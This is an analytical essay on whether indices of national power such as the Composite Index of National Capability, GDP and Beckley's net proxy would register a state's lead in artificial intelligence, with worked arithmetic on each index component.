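# Would measures of national power register an advantage in artificial intelligence?

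## What do indices of national power count, and what would an AI-based advantage be?

An index of national power is a number computed from statistics about a country and used to compare its strength with that of other countries. Scholars of international relations use such indices to study the causes of war, and governments use these or similar measures to judge who is ahead. The best-known index dates from the 1960s and combines figures for population, steel, energy, soldiers and military budgets. It includes no measure of artificial intelligence, but it might still register an AI advantage indirectly if AI raised steel output or military budgets. Whether it would miss a state that owed much of its strength to AI depends on what exactly the index counts and what it would mean for a state's strength to come from AI.

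### Resources and outcomes

In ordinary speech, a powerful country is one that has a lot of resources, such as people, money and weapons, or one that gets its way. The two often go together but sometimes diverge widely. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that power is strictly a capacity, something like the probability of prevailing over resistance, rather than either of these. People who try to measure it tend to measure something related instead.

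Inferring a country's power from the results it gets is a mistake that Kitchen calls the exercise fallacy. The United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, yet few people would say that North Vietnam was the more powerful country in the 1960s. The opposite mistake, which he calls the vehicle fallacy, is to treat resources such as soldiers and money as if they were power itself. Resources have an effect only in a particular interaction with a particular opponent, and weapons that decide one dispute may be useless in another.

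Most scholars nevertheless measure power by resources rather than results, and for decent reasons. A government wants to know who is powerful before a contest, when there is no result to measure. If the winner of a war is defined as the stronger side, it is also circular to say that it won because it was stronger. And results depend on luck, geography, and how much each side cared, as well as on strength. Measuring resources avoids these problems, and statistical offices publish figures on them every year.

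There is a gap between what these indices count and what scholars want to know. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the codebook for an earlier release of the data behind the best-known index, acknowledges this openly. It defines power as a nation's ability "to exercise and resist influence" and treats material capabilities as one of many factors in it. It adds that the project never set out to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war. A separate literature tests how well the indices do predict success.

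### The Composite Index of National Capability

The index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to assemble comparable data on wars and the states that fight them. The political scientist J. David Singer and his colleagues compiled the first data set in the 1960s, for major powers only. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey used it in an article on how the distribution of capabilities relates to war between major powers. The project later extended the data to every state in the international system. Its announcement of the latest release, *(NMC) Data v7 Available, New Data Host*, fairly describes CINC scores as "ubiquitous in the study of war and peace".

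A CINC score is the average of six shares. For each of six resources, researchers add up the world total for a given year and work out what fraction of it a state has. Then they take the plain mean:

**CINC = (share of total population + share of urban population + share of iron and steel production + share of primary energy consumption + share of military personnel + share of military spending) ÷ 6**

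| Component | What the project counts |
|---|---|
| Total population | Residents of the state |
| Urban population | Residents of cities above a size threshold (100,000 people; 300,000 in the figures from 2002) |
| Iron and steel production | Tons |
| Primary energy consumption | Energy use, expressed as tons of coal |
| Military personnel | Active troops ready for use against foreign adversaries on 1 January; no reserves |
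| Military spending | The total military budget, in US dollars since 1914 |

A state with 300,000 soldiers, in a world that has 20 million, holds a share of 0.015 in military personnel. In the codebook's worked example, a state has shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, and its score is their average, 0.031. That is higher than five of the six shares, so one strong component can raise a state's score noticeably. Where a figure is missing, researchers average the remaining shares. A state that had all the world's people, steel, energy use and soldiers would score 1. According to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the manual page for software that conflict researchers use, the highest scores on record are those of the United States in 1945.

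A typing error shows how much one component can affect a country's score. An early edition of the data credited Russia with 15.2 million military personnel in 2000, when the correct figure was about 1 million. According to the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, correcting that one entry cut Russia's score for the year from 0.11 to 0.05.

The project chose these six old-fashioned indicators because it needed to compare states from 1816 to the present, which required measures that meant something in every year and roughly the same thing throughout. Steel production and troop numbers meet that requirement, but a count of computer chips would be zero for every state for most of the period, and any indicator tailored to the present would fail in the same way.

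The Correlates of War Project made two further choices that matter a great deal for AI. First, it counts every unit within a component equally, so each soldier counts the same, whatever his training or equipment. The project admits that this assumption is sometimes questionable, but keeps it because weighting nations differently would raise questions it was not ready to take on. (Military spending is a partial exception, since better equipment usually costs more.) Second, it leaves out political institutions and the professional competence of those who run national security, reasoning that these affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities but are not themselves capabilities. Much of what people expect AI to do for a state, such as letting the same ministry handle more cases or the same army plan faster, would count as efficiency under this distinction.

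The equal weights have drawn criticism from the start. Kitchen makes a broader objection, that no common standard exists for adding one kind of power resource to another, so any single number for national power rests on arbitrary choices. He seems right, since no theory establishes that a tenth of the world's steel is worth a tenth of its soldiers. The usual defence is that the weights hardly matter. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which other weightings made no meaningful difference and adding nuclear weapons as a seventh component changed the results only marginally.

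That defence is weaker than it looks. If six indicators mostly rise and fall together, almost any weighting of them will give a similar answer, but that doesn't show that the index can measure the power of a state whose strength lies in something none of the six tracks. Nuclear weapons, added as a seventh component with equal weight, make up only a seventh of the score. An index that hardly changes when they are added may be slow to register new sources of power rather than robust.

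The current release, version 7.0, covers 1816 to 2022, so it ends in the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026), a metadata page for one of the six components, dates the release to 25 February 2026.

### GDP, and the difference between gross and net

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year, is an alternative to the whole index rather than one of its six components. Kitchen calls it perhaps the most widely used stand-in for national power. The case for it goes back to 1958, when the political scientist A.F.K. Organski proposed a close relative, gross national product. As Fisunoglu and colleagues describe the argument, power comes from a population's ability to produce, and a government that feels threatened can turn civilian output into military output, so there is no need to count soldiers separately.

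The choice between CINC and GDP affects whether and when China is found to have overtaken the United States. China's CINC score passed that of the United States in 1995. Fisunoglu and colleagues found that China's GDP passed that of the United States around 2015 when measured at purchasing power parity, which corrects for the lower prices of many things in poorer countries, but that it had not done so without this correction. They regard the CINC result as plainly wrong because few observers thought China dominated world politics from the mid-1990s. This is the kind of judgement by eye that Kitchen complains about, but it is probably correct.

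CINC and GDP both measure gross resources, meaning everything a state produces or fields before any costs are subtracted. Net resources are what remains after the costs of production, of sustaining the population and of security.

The distinction matters most for large, poor countries. A billion farmers who eat most of what they grow add a lot to a country's gross resources and little to what its government could spend on a fleet. Nobody publishes accounts of net resources, however, so the political scientist Michael Beckley uses a stand-in, the net proxy:

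**net proxy = GDP × GDP per person = GDP² ÷ population**

The second form follows from the first because GDP per person is GDP divided by population. The proxy multiplies GDP by output per person, a rough sign of how much a country has left over, rather than subtracting anything. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $20 trillion, but one has a billion people and the other has 250 million. Output per person is $20,000 in the first and $80,000 in the second, so the second is four times as strong on the net proxy. The proxy's unit, dollars squared per person, has no meaning, so only the ratios between countries are useful.

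### What it would mean to be ahead in AI

A state has an AI-based advantage if it can better achieve its aims because it has better AI systems, has more of them in use, or uses them better. How the systems work helps explain why these three sources are separate.

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, together with a program that uses them to turn an input (a question, a photograph, some computer code) into an output. To train a model, developers give it examples and tasks, measure how far its output falls short, adjust the numbers slightly to improve it, and repeat this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialised chips. Running the trained model is called inference. Training is mostly an upfront expense, while inference adds a cost with every answer because each one uses chips and electricity. "Compute" means the computing capacity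 for both, and a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date.

Now imagine two states that match each other in population, steel, soldiers and GDP, and let one of them pull ahead.

A country might have better models than its rival. Its systems can then do things that the rival's cannot, however many the rival runs, such as finding a software flaw that every weaker model overlooks.

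A state with an AI-based advantage might have the same models as a rival and ten times as much compute to run them on. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run on, so the stock of chips limits how many copies can work at once. The state with more compute can put ten times as many copies on a problem, or let each one work for longer.

A state might also have the same models and compute as its rival but use them more effectively. For example, its tax office, shipyards and military staffs might have reorganized their work around AI, while people in the rival state mostly use it to edit emails.

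These three advantages have very different observable signs. Compute requires large buildings, expensive hardware and a lot of power. A better model may be just a set of files, and the data centre that holds it looks like any other from the outside. Skilful use is spread across thousands of workplaces. There is little reason to expect one statistic to measure all three equally well.

The three also depend on one another. An excellent model achieves very little without chips to run it, and compute available for training today may yield a better model next year. If one state has better models and another uses its models more widely, there is no agreed way to say which is ahead. This is a smaller version of Kitchen's problem of adding unlike things.

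Ownership complicates counting AI as national power more than it does counting steel or soldiers, because private companies train most frontier models and sell access to them across borders. A model strengthens a state only as far as the state's government, armed forces and economy can use it, and it gives little advantage over a rival whose citizens can rent the same model at the same price.

### A test for the measures

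Four questions apply to every measure in the following chapters: whether it changes when the advantage grows, and whether it does so in the right direction, by a fitting amount, and in time.

A measure can fail each of these even when AI is not involved. It can stay the same when a state gets stronger, or change when the state's power has not. Kitchen relates that a routine statistical revision in 2014 raised Nigeria's GDP by 89 percent, and no serious scholar concluded that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful. A measure can also move in the wrong direction. A country that learns to heat the same homes and run the same factories on less fuel is better off, but its share of world energy consumption falls, which lowers its CINC score.

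The amount is the hardest to judge, because nobody has a true scale of power to compare the measure with. Still, some errors are large enough to see. Kitchen advises analysts to ask whether rank or distance matters in a given field of competition, and a measure can get the rank right but the distance badly wrong. It might correctly place one state ahead of another but show a narrow lead when the real power gap (the difference in their capabilities) is wide. For a government deciding whether to stand firm in a dispute, the size of the gap may matter more than the order.

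Even a new edition of CINC can be years out of date. A government that consulted the latest edition in March 2026 to see how it stood against a rival would find its score for 2022.

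## How well have these indices predicted who prevails?

If an index measures power, the state with the higher score should usually win when two states clash. Michael Beckley, who favours the net proxy over gross measures, tested this in *The Power of Nations* (2018) on 54 bilateral wars (one state on each side) and 276 militarized disputes from 1816 to 2010. A militarized dispute is a recorded case in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another, so many involve no shooting. Beckley included only disputes that one side won. For GDP, CINC and the net proxy, he counted how often the side with the higher score prevailed.

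| Measure | Wars won by the side that was ahead | Disputes won by the side that was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| Net proxy | 78% | 70% |

All three measures did better than a coin toss, which would pick the winner half the time. CINC picked the winner in 70 percent of the 54 wars, or about 38, and a coin would do that well roughly once in 500 tries. Still, the side with the higher CINC score lost three in ten wars and more than a third of the disputes, even though these conflicts involved ordinary industrial-age power and not AI.

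GDP and CINC differed by about one war in the number of winners they correctly predicted, and they did equally well on disputes. CINC's figures on steel, energy and soldiers were almost no better than GDP alone at predicting who won.

The net proxy did better than both, though it is hard to say how much better. It correctly predicted the winner of about four more wars than CINC did. Only wars in which the two measures favoured different sides can show which is better. The evidence for the net proxy is strongest if there were four such wars and it was right in all of them. If the two measures were equally likely to be right in each, that would happen one time in sixteen. If they disagreed more often and the net proxy was right in most of those wars, the evidence is weaker.

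In disputes, the net proxy leads by about 17 cases, which is more persuasive. If the measures disagreed in 50 disputes, the net proxy was right in about 33 of them, and luck alone would produce a result that good about one time in 60. If they disagreed in 100, luck alone would produce the same lead about one time in 15.

Beckley also reran 24 published studies, replacing their conventional measures of power with the net proxy, and the statistical models fitted the data better in most cases. This test is useful because other people designed the studies. But power is often only a background variable in such work, so a better fit is weak evidence that the proxy predicts who wins.

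He admits that the number of cases is small and that states choose which disputes to enter. A government that expects to lose badly will usually give way before a dispute starts, so its concession never enters the data. The cases where a power gap mattered most are therefore missing, and in many of those that remain the weaker side had some reason for confidence, such as difficult terrain or a cause it cared about more. This selection probably makes every measure look worse at predicting outcomes than it is.

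Selection may also bias the comparison between measures. If governments judge one another by the size of their armies and industries, they will avoid fights that look lopsided on those figures. The fights that do happen will then be close on CINC, which makes their outcomes harder to predict with it. Selection would not have the same effect on a measure that governments ignore, which could explain part of the net proxy's lead.

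### "Barely better than random guessing"

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) found that the capability ratio, the usual way to compare two states' CINC scores, was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes. A common version of the ratio divides one side's score by the sum of both, so a state with a score of 0.15 that faces one with 0.05 has a ratio of 0.75.

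This seems to contradict Beckley, who found that the side with the higher CINC score won 64 percent of disputes. Both findings can be true, because the results depend heavily on which disputes the sample includes, how draws are counted, and how predictions are scored.

Beckley's 276 disputes are a small part of the more than 2,000 militarized disputes that the Correlates of War Project lists for roughly the same period. Most of those ended without a winner, as when one state moved some troops or fired on a fishing boat and the other protested. Beckley considered only disputes that had a winner and asked which side it was. A test of dispute outcomes in general also has to account for draws, and the capability ratio gives little help there. Strong states drop a great many disputes with weak ones, even when a very lopsided ratio might suggest that the strong state will win.

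The scoring rule matters about as much. Beckley counted correct picks. In another standard method, forecasters give probabilities, and each forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The penalty is small if they gave the right outcome 90 percent and large if they gave it 5 percent.

Take an index that picks the right winner in 64 percent of decisive disputes. The obvious way to use it is to give the side ahead a 64 percent chance every time. The average penalty is then

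**−(0.64 × ln 0.64 + 0.36 × ln 0.36) ≈ 0.653**

A forecaster who always answers 50 percent has a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.693. Using the index has reduced that penalty by less than 6 percent.

The calculation can also include draws. If, for illustration, 80 disputes in 100 end without a winner, a forecaster who knows only that would give 80 percent to a draw and 10 percent to each side, for an average penalty of about 0.639. A forecaster who also has the index would still give 80 percent to a draw, but would give 12.8 percent to the side it ranks ahead and 7.2 percent to the other. That lowers the average penalty to about 0.631, an improvement of just over 1 percent.

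The index is equally good in both calculations, and the same weak signal can be described as "right 64 percent of the time" or "barely better than guessing."

Which description is more useful depends on what a measure of power is for. If power is the capacity to prevail, as it is for Kitchen, draws should be counted, because a state that gets a draw has not prevailed. But a draw between two states that barely cared about the quarrel is poor evidence about the strength of either. CINC does not look precise in either test.

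### A score learned from past disputes

Carroll and Kenkel then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. They took the same data as CINC but used machine learning to derive the formula. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict research, explains that the score uses each of the six CINC components as a separate predictor of military victory in conflicts between two countries. An ensemble algorithm, which combines the predictions of several methods, then estimates the probability that country A would win if it fought country B.

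CINC weights its components equally, but a learning algorithm doesn't have to. It might estimate that extra soldiers matter a lot between two poor states and hardly at all between two rich ones, or that a large population helps only a state that also has a large military budget. DOE gives a result for each pair of countries, so there is no DOE ranking of individual countries like the ones people make from CINC.

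Carroll and Kenkel report that DOE is an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio at predicting how disputes end. This undermines the claim, common among defenders of CINC, that the choice of weights hardly matters. The six components evidently held much information that was lost in a plain average. DOE may still predict poorly in absolute terms. If the capability ratio improves on guessing by about 1 percent, as in the invented example above, an improvement roughly ten times as large is still only about 12 percent.

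They also replaced the standard measure of power with DOE in 18 published analyses that use power as a control variable. The fit usually improved, both on the data used to estimate the models and on held-out data. In a separate replication of a 2008 study by Reed and others, the swap changed the conclusion. With DOE, conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from existing arrangements had a preponderance of power, contrary to the original finding.

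*The Balance of Power and War* attaches less importance to the choice of measure. Its author has compared many measures and reports that they all correlate strongly, so the choice is unlikely to make a massive difference to a piece of research. That is probably true for most studies, but the choice may matter more for a state that is unusual in the respect on which the measures differ.

The same chapter shows how fragile results in this field can be. It uses CINC to test whether power imbalances lead to conflict, with data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2014. When each pair appears twice a year, once for each state that might start a fight, the stronger state is more likely to start one. This supports the theory that a balance of power keeps the peace. When each pair appears only once a year and the outcome is whether a fight breaks out, bigger imbalances go with fewer fights. This supports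 the theory's main rival, power transition theory, which holds that near-equality is dangerous.

The paper leaves open why the results differ. They may not conflict, because lopsided pairs of states could fight less often overall while the stronger state starts most of the fights that do occur.

Either way, the effect is small. In the first version, a state whose CINC score is ten times its neighbour's has about 21 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation than a state whose score matches its neighbour's, other things being equal. The odds are tiny to begin with, and the chapter describes the change in predicted probability as negligible.

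Beckley objects that DOE is trained on the outcomes it predicts, which would make it circular as an explanation of who wins. The net proxy has no fitted weights, so nobody could have tuned it to the 276 disputes in the same way, though Beckley was free to choose among formulas.

One objection to DOE is that its algorithm may have memorised old disputes. A good score on cases held back from training would answer that. Another is that DOE measures expected success rather than the sources of success. This is true but not obviously a fault, since an estimate of the chance that A beats B is closer to Kitchen's definition of power than a share of world steel is. However, DOE doesn't explain why A is likely to win, which becomes a serious problem when the sources of success change.

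### Could such a score learn what AI is worth?

AI is such a change, and a score fitted to past conflicts has no way to learn a weight for it. The difficulty is easiest to see if the model is just a weighted sum of the six components with a seventh term for AI:

**score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + w₇a**

In nearly every dispute since 1816, *a* was zero for both sides. Zero times any weight is zero, so the model would fit the historical record equally well whether w₇ were 0.1 or 1,000. A more elaborate algorithm couldn't learn anything from a column of zeros either.

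New disputes will slowly supply some data. Beckley's 276 decisive disputes over 195 years average about 1.4 a year, so a decade would add about 14. Few of those would involve two states with a large AI gap, and fewer still would be decided by it. By the time there were enough cases to estimate a weight for AI, that weight would reflect the AI systems of ten or twenty years earlier.

If *a* stood for something with a longer history, such as computers in general, the algorithm would have several decades of variation to fit. The resulting weight would reflect how much computers helped the winners of late twentieth-century disputes. Applying it to AI would mean assuming that AI strengthens states in the same way and to the same degree as computers did. That assumption may be reasonable, but it needs an argument about technology, because the dispute record can't justify it.

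### The Soviet Union, strong in steel and weak in computing

The Cold War is one historical case of two great rivals with a wide gap in computing. During the 1970s the Soviet Union had a higher CINC score than the United States because it had more people and soldiers and made more steel.

Ray Cline, a former senior official at the US Central Intelligence Agency, went much further. In 1977 his own index rated the Soviet Union as twice as powerful as the United States. Cline's formula was

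**perceived power = (critical mass + economic capability + military capability) × (strategic purpose + national will)**

where critical mass means population and territory. The first bracket resembles other indices in that it adds up points for resources. The second is a judgement by the analyst. Because Cline multiplied the two, a difference of opinion about resolve can swamp everything else. Give two states 400 points each for resources, then score one at 1.4 for purpose and will and the other at 0.7, and the first ends up with 560 points against 280. Cline deserves some credit for including will, since it does affect who prevails, as the Vietnam War had just shown. But he had no good way to measure it, and an unmeasured quantity is a bad thing to multiply by.

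Neither index included computing, where the Soviet Union was weak. Its main family of mainframe computers in the 1970s copied IBM designs. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, fourteen years after Cline's rating.

CINC favoured the wrong side, and the case is a real warning because the error was large, concerned the two most important states in the world, and lasted for years. It is much weaker evidence that CINC failed because it ignored information technology, which is what would make the case a precedent for AI. The Soviet economy had plenty of other troubles, including poor harvests and factories that used far more steel and energy than Western ones to make the same goods. Because CINC counted steel and energy without adjusting for how efficiently they were used, it would have overrated the Soviet Union even if Soviet computers had been excellent.

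The net proxy gives a very different result for the same rivalry. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, which later estimates suggest is generous to the Soviets, and the Soviet population was about 18 percent larger, the Soviet score is 0.5² ÷ 1.18, or roughly a fifth of the American score. The proxy shows this gap even though it doesn't include any measure of computing. Perhaps it works because rich societies are usually good at many things, including computing. If so, it would register an AI lead only where that lead accompanied high output per person.

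The true balance of power is also somewhat uncertain, because the two superpowers never fought each other directly. Whatever the state of its computers, the Soviet Union could have destroyed every large American city within hours. A measure that put Soviet strength at a fifth of American strength would have badly understated that threat.

### Kitchen's alternative

Kitchen would say it is a mistake to look for a right answer. The superpowers were near equals in nuclear weapons by the late 1970s, but the United States was far ahead in computing. In his view, there is no further fact about which was more powerful overall, and the idea of a single quantity of national power existing in the abstract "makes little or no sense".

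Kitchen allows that adding up different forms of power could work if states could easily convert one into another. We can add dollars to euros because banks exchange them at a known rate, but there is no such rate between submarines and diplomatic goodwill. Adding would also make sense if a single issue dominated world politics, because analysts could then weight each resource by its contribution to that issue. Kitchen holds that neither condition is met, because most resources convert poorly and states want power for many different purposes. He also rejects the old view that military force is the highest form of power and ultimately settles everything else. Superior force often fails to decide even armed conflicts, and nuclear-armed states have had serious disputes without using significant force against each other.

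He proposes instead to assess power one domain at a time. By a domain he means an aspect of another state's behaviour that a government wants to affect, rather than a branch of the armed forces or a type of resource. Within each domain the analyst works through four matters:

- the causal chain that leads from the thing measured to the capability, and from the capability to an effect on the other side
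- the nature of advantage, including whether rank or distance counts, whether the leader takes a disproportionate share, and whether there are chokepoints
- the appropriate statistic, such as a total, a world share or a figure per person
- the quality of the data, which should as far as possible describe the resource itself rather than a stand-in for it

He is wary of stand-ins such as military spending, because cost overruns, bigger pensions for veterans and corrupt procurement raise the figure without adding capability. A single year's spending also leaves out the ships and aircraft that a state bought earlier and still has.

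Suppose a government wants to know whether a rival could deter it from intervening in a regional crisis by threatening its electricity grid. The rival uses AI models to search the grid's software for flaws. More computing capacity lets it run more copies of the models, and the more flaws they find, the more credible the threat. But a slightly better model may matter more than ten times the chips if one overlooked flaw is enough to bring the grid down, and the advantage might disappear if the defender can patch flaws as fast as the attacker finds them. A national total of chips, or of anything else, would leave out most of these factors.

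A list of a state's advantages does not show what it can do with them. To test this, Kitchen recommends war games, exercises in which a team plays the adversary, and stress tests. The players work through a specified contest and discover what each side is prepared to use, in what order and with what losses. Repeated rounds can show whether a strong but half-interested state gets distracted while a weaker one persists. He recommends these simulations mainly because officials often know their country's position well enough but misjudge what they can achieve with it. The United States, for example, used the dollar's central role to impose severe financial sanctions, which led to calls for payment systems and reserve currencies that it does not control.

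This advice seems sound for someone planning a particular policy, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI, which could matter in many domains at once. Separate teams assessing naval strength, cyber operations and trade leverage might each note a modest change without noticing that the same stock of chips and models contributes to all of them. They might also count that stock several times, even though a chip being used to search for software flaws can't plan naval logistics at the same time.

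The other weakness is that nobody can check a simulation of a new technology against experience. War game designers have to decide in advance what the AI systems can do, and that decision may determine who wins. Simulations might well do better than the indices, but Kitchen reports no hit rate for comparison with Beckley's 70 or 78 percent.

### The case for keeping a single number

Kitchen concedes that aggregate measures are a useful baseline for building theories. A scholar who wants to know whether wars are more common when two great powers are evenly matched needs figures for many countries over many years, and can't run a war game for every pair of states since 1816. He objects when officials treat these research tools as guides to policy. He compares these officials to people who buy a fitness tracker to get healthy and end up caring only about their step count. During the Vietnam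 War, for example, American defence officials tracked enemy body counts as a measure of progress, with perverse results.

The objection that resources don't convert into one another is also weaker over long periods. A government can't turn a shipyard into a chip factory during a crisis, but over twenty years it can tax shipbuilding and subsidise chipmaking. This may be why GDP did about as well as CINC in Beckley's test, since wealth is the form of power that converts most easily, given time. A single number is therefore easier to defend as an estimate of what a state could become over decades than of what it could do next month. A lead in AI that lasts only a year or two may end before any conversion takes place.

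Another advantage of a numerical index is that people can prove it wrong. CINC ranks every pair of states in every year, so Beckley could check its rankings against the outcomes of wars, and we know that the state with the higher score lost about three times out of ten. A careful essay on the many dimensions of Soviet power in 1977 would probably have been a better guide than Cline's index, but its author could have defended it whatever happened next.

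Finally, governments can't avoid adding up unlike things. A finance ministry dividing a fixed budget between warships, diplomats and data centres is judging their relative worth, even if it never writes down the weights. The ministry would still have to make that judgment if it had Kitchen's studies, but they could make it better informed, particularly by showing where an advantage in one domain is worthless in another.

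## How would a CINC score change if one state pulled far ahead in AI?

CINC is the average of a state's shares of six world totals, so AI can affect the score only by changing at least one of those shares. A gain of one percentage point in any share adds a sixth of a percentage point to the score.

| Component | Invented state's share of the world total | Points it adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
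| Total population | 4% | 0.67 |
| Urban population | 5% | 0.83 |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 0.67 |
| Primary energy consumption | 16% | 2.67 |
| Military spending | 36% | 6.00 |
| Military personnel | 5% | 0.83 |
| **CINC score** | | **11.7%** |

These are roughly the proportions of a rich country with a very large military budget, which supplies just over half of the score.

### People and cities

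If the state ran enough AI systems to do the office work of 50 million people, neither population component would change, because AI systems don't count as residents. If 50 million human workers moved there from abroad, the state's share of a world population of 8.2 billion would rise from 4 to 4.6 percent. That would add 0.1 points to its score, and more if they settled in large cities.

AI might still affect population indirectly. Better medicine could lengthen lives and an economic boom could attract immigrants, which would raise the score, but remote work could let people leave the cities, which would lower it. These effects would be slow, and it is unclear whether they would raise or lower the score overall.

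### Steel

The Correlates of War Project acknowledges in its codebook that steel output is falling in some highly developed states as they move from heavy industry to computers and information processing. It still uses steel as an indicator because the decline mirrors a wider one in durable goods such as cars. This is a fair reason to think steel still measures heavy industry, but keeping it means a state loses points as it moves to the next stage of development. If engineers and capital moved into AI and the invented state's steel share fell from 4 to 3 percent, its score would fall by 0.17 points.

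The project has also discussed adding semiconductors or personal computers, but it had not reached a decision by the time of the 2017 codebook. It has changed this component once before, from pig iron for the years through 1899 to steel from 1900. That switch was easy because by 1910 nearly every country that had made iron in the nineteenth century held the same rank in steel as it had in pig iron. A switch to chips would be harder, because it would reveal a new leader only if countries ranked differently in chips than in steel, and scores would then jump in the year of the change even though no country's power had.

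AI could also raise steel output, since data centres and the power stations that supply them contain a lot of steel. But CINC counts steel for the country that produces it, so a state that imports steel beams for its data centres raises the score of the exporter, which may be its main rival.

### Energy

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and only some of that was for AI. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules, or about 167,000 TWh.

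If the invented state went overnight from hosting none of these data centres to hosting all of them, its share of world energy use would rise by 485 ÷ 167,000, or about 0.29 percentage points. Its CINC score would rise by a sixth of that, or **0.05 points**.

This counts only the energy in the electricity itself. A gas-fired power station that is 40 percent efficient burns 2.5 units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity it supplies. If such stations powered all the data centres, the state's energy share would rise by 0.73 percentage points and its score by **0.12 points**.

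The figure that applies depends on the power source. The codebook counts electricity from fossil fuels by the energy in the fuel burned, but counts hydroelectric power by the energy in the electricity alone. The same data centre therefore adds 2.5 times as much to a state's score if it runs on gas as it does if it runs on hydroelectric power.

Either way, the amounts are tiny. Suppose the invented state and one rival hosted all the world's data centres between them, and the state's used ten times as much electricity as the rival's. That lead would make a difference of only 0.04 to 0.10 points between their scores.

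Energy use is also a poor guide to how fast AI is growing. Enlit World, an energy-industry site, reports the IEA's finding that the power used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year. It also reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. With an unchanged mix of tasks, these centres would have done at least 15 times as many tasks on 1.5 times as much electricity. The true multiple is probably lower because people are turning to more energy-intensive uses, but electricity use would still greatly understate the growth.

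### Military spending

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The invented state's 36 percent of that would be about $1,039 billion. This is a little more than the $954 billion that the United States spent, a figure given in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*. Now let the state spend an extra $50 billion a year on military AI. Its new share is

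**(1,039 + 50) ÷ (2,887 + 50) ≈ 37.1 percent**

This is 1.1 percentage points higher than before, so the CINC score rises by about 0.2 points. The score should rise, but it would rise by the same amount if the state spent the $50 billion on warships it never used.

Events unrelated to AI can easily hide a change of this size. The Correlates of War Project converts military budgets into dollars at market exchange rates, so if the invented state's currency rose by 10 percent against all others, its score would go up by almost 0.4 points, twice the effect of the AI programme. The score also depends on what other states spend. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, found that military spending outside the United States grew by 9.2 percent in 2025. If the invented state's rivals increased their budgets that fast while it added only its $50 billion for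 AI, its score would fall by 0.16 points.

Falling prices are a more lasting problem. Suppose the price of a given amount of military AI halves every year. A capability that costs $50 billion in the first year then costs $25 billion in the second and $12.5 billion in the third. Its contribution to the score drops from 0.18 points to 0.09 and then to 0.05, though the armed forces can do the same things as before.

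If the price of AI halved every year, a government might well keep spending $50 billion a year and buy more of it. After three years it would have eight times the capability, but its score would not have changed. Prices fall for rivals too, so if CINC compared AI spending separately, a state's share might still be a fair guide to its share of military AI. But CINC adds AI spending to the cost of food, fuel and ships, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast. AI therefore counts for less and less of the total, however useful it becomes.

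Private companies pay for most AI development, and their spending doesn't enter this component. Researchers adjust military budgets upward for other government spending that adds to military capacity, but a company's data centres aren't in any government's budget. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025. If the invented state counted $400 billion as military spending, its score would rise by 1.3 points. Counting all of it would be wrong, since the companies built most of these data centres for civilian customers, but a government at war might be able to commandeer some of them.

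### Soldiers

If the state has 5 of every 100 soldiers in the world and replaces half of them with machines, its share falls to 2.5 of every 97.5, or 2.6 percent. Its CINC score falls by 0.4 points.

The state's fighting strength may have risen after it replaced soldiers with machines, since machines can work without sleep and a government may be willing to send them where it wouldn't send people. But the machines may also fail badly once an enemy learns to jam them. The state's CINC score falls by 0.4 points in either case, because the personnel component doesn't count machines.

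The machines would raise the state's military spending if they cost more than the soldiers they replaced, but the state would have to spend about $114 billion more a year to regain the lost 0.4 points. If the machines cost less and the military budget fell by $50 billion, the state would lose another 0.2 points, so automating its army cheaply would leave it with a lower CINC score than doing so at greater expense.

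Recorded troop numbers can change sharply even without new technology. In the project's source, Switzerland's armed forces fell from 28,000 in 2003 to 4,000 in 2005, then rose to 23,000 by 2008. The codebook attributes the drop to an army reform. Switzerland's actual military strength seems unlikely to have fallen and recovered that much.

### Adding up the changes

| Change in the invented state | Effect on its CINC score |
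|---|---|
| AI systems do the work of 50 million people | None from population |
| It hosts all the world's data centres | +0.05 to +0.12 points |
| It spends an extra $50 billion a year on military AI | +0.18 points |
| It replaces half its soldiers with machines | −0.41 points |

If all this happened at once, the state's score would fall slightly, from 11.7 percent to about 11.5 or 11.6. If it kept all its soldiers, its score would rise to 11.9 or 12.0. For comparison, the typing error in Russia's troop numbers moved that country's score by about 6 percentage points.

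These errors all arise because CINC counts inputs, so a state that uses AI to do the same with fewer resources scores lower. Fisunoglu and colleagues describe the reverse error, in which CINC exaggerated Soviet strength, and attribute it mainly to the huge share of resources that the country devoted to its military.

Weighting CINC's components equally makes the problem worse. In the codebook's illustrative world of 20 million soldiers, 0.29 percent of the total is 58,000. An extra 58,000 soldiers would therefore add about as much to a state's score as all the world's data centres, if these ran on hydroelectric power, but it's hard to believe that any general staff would value the two equally.

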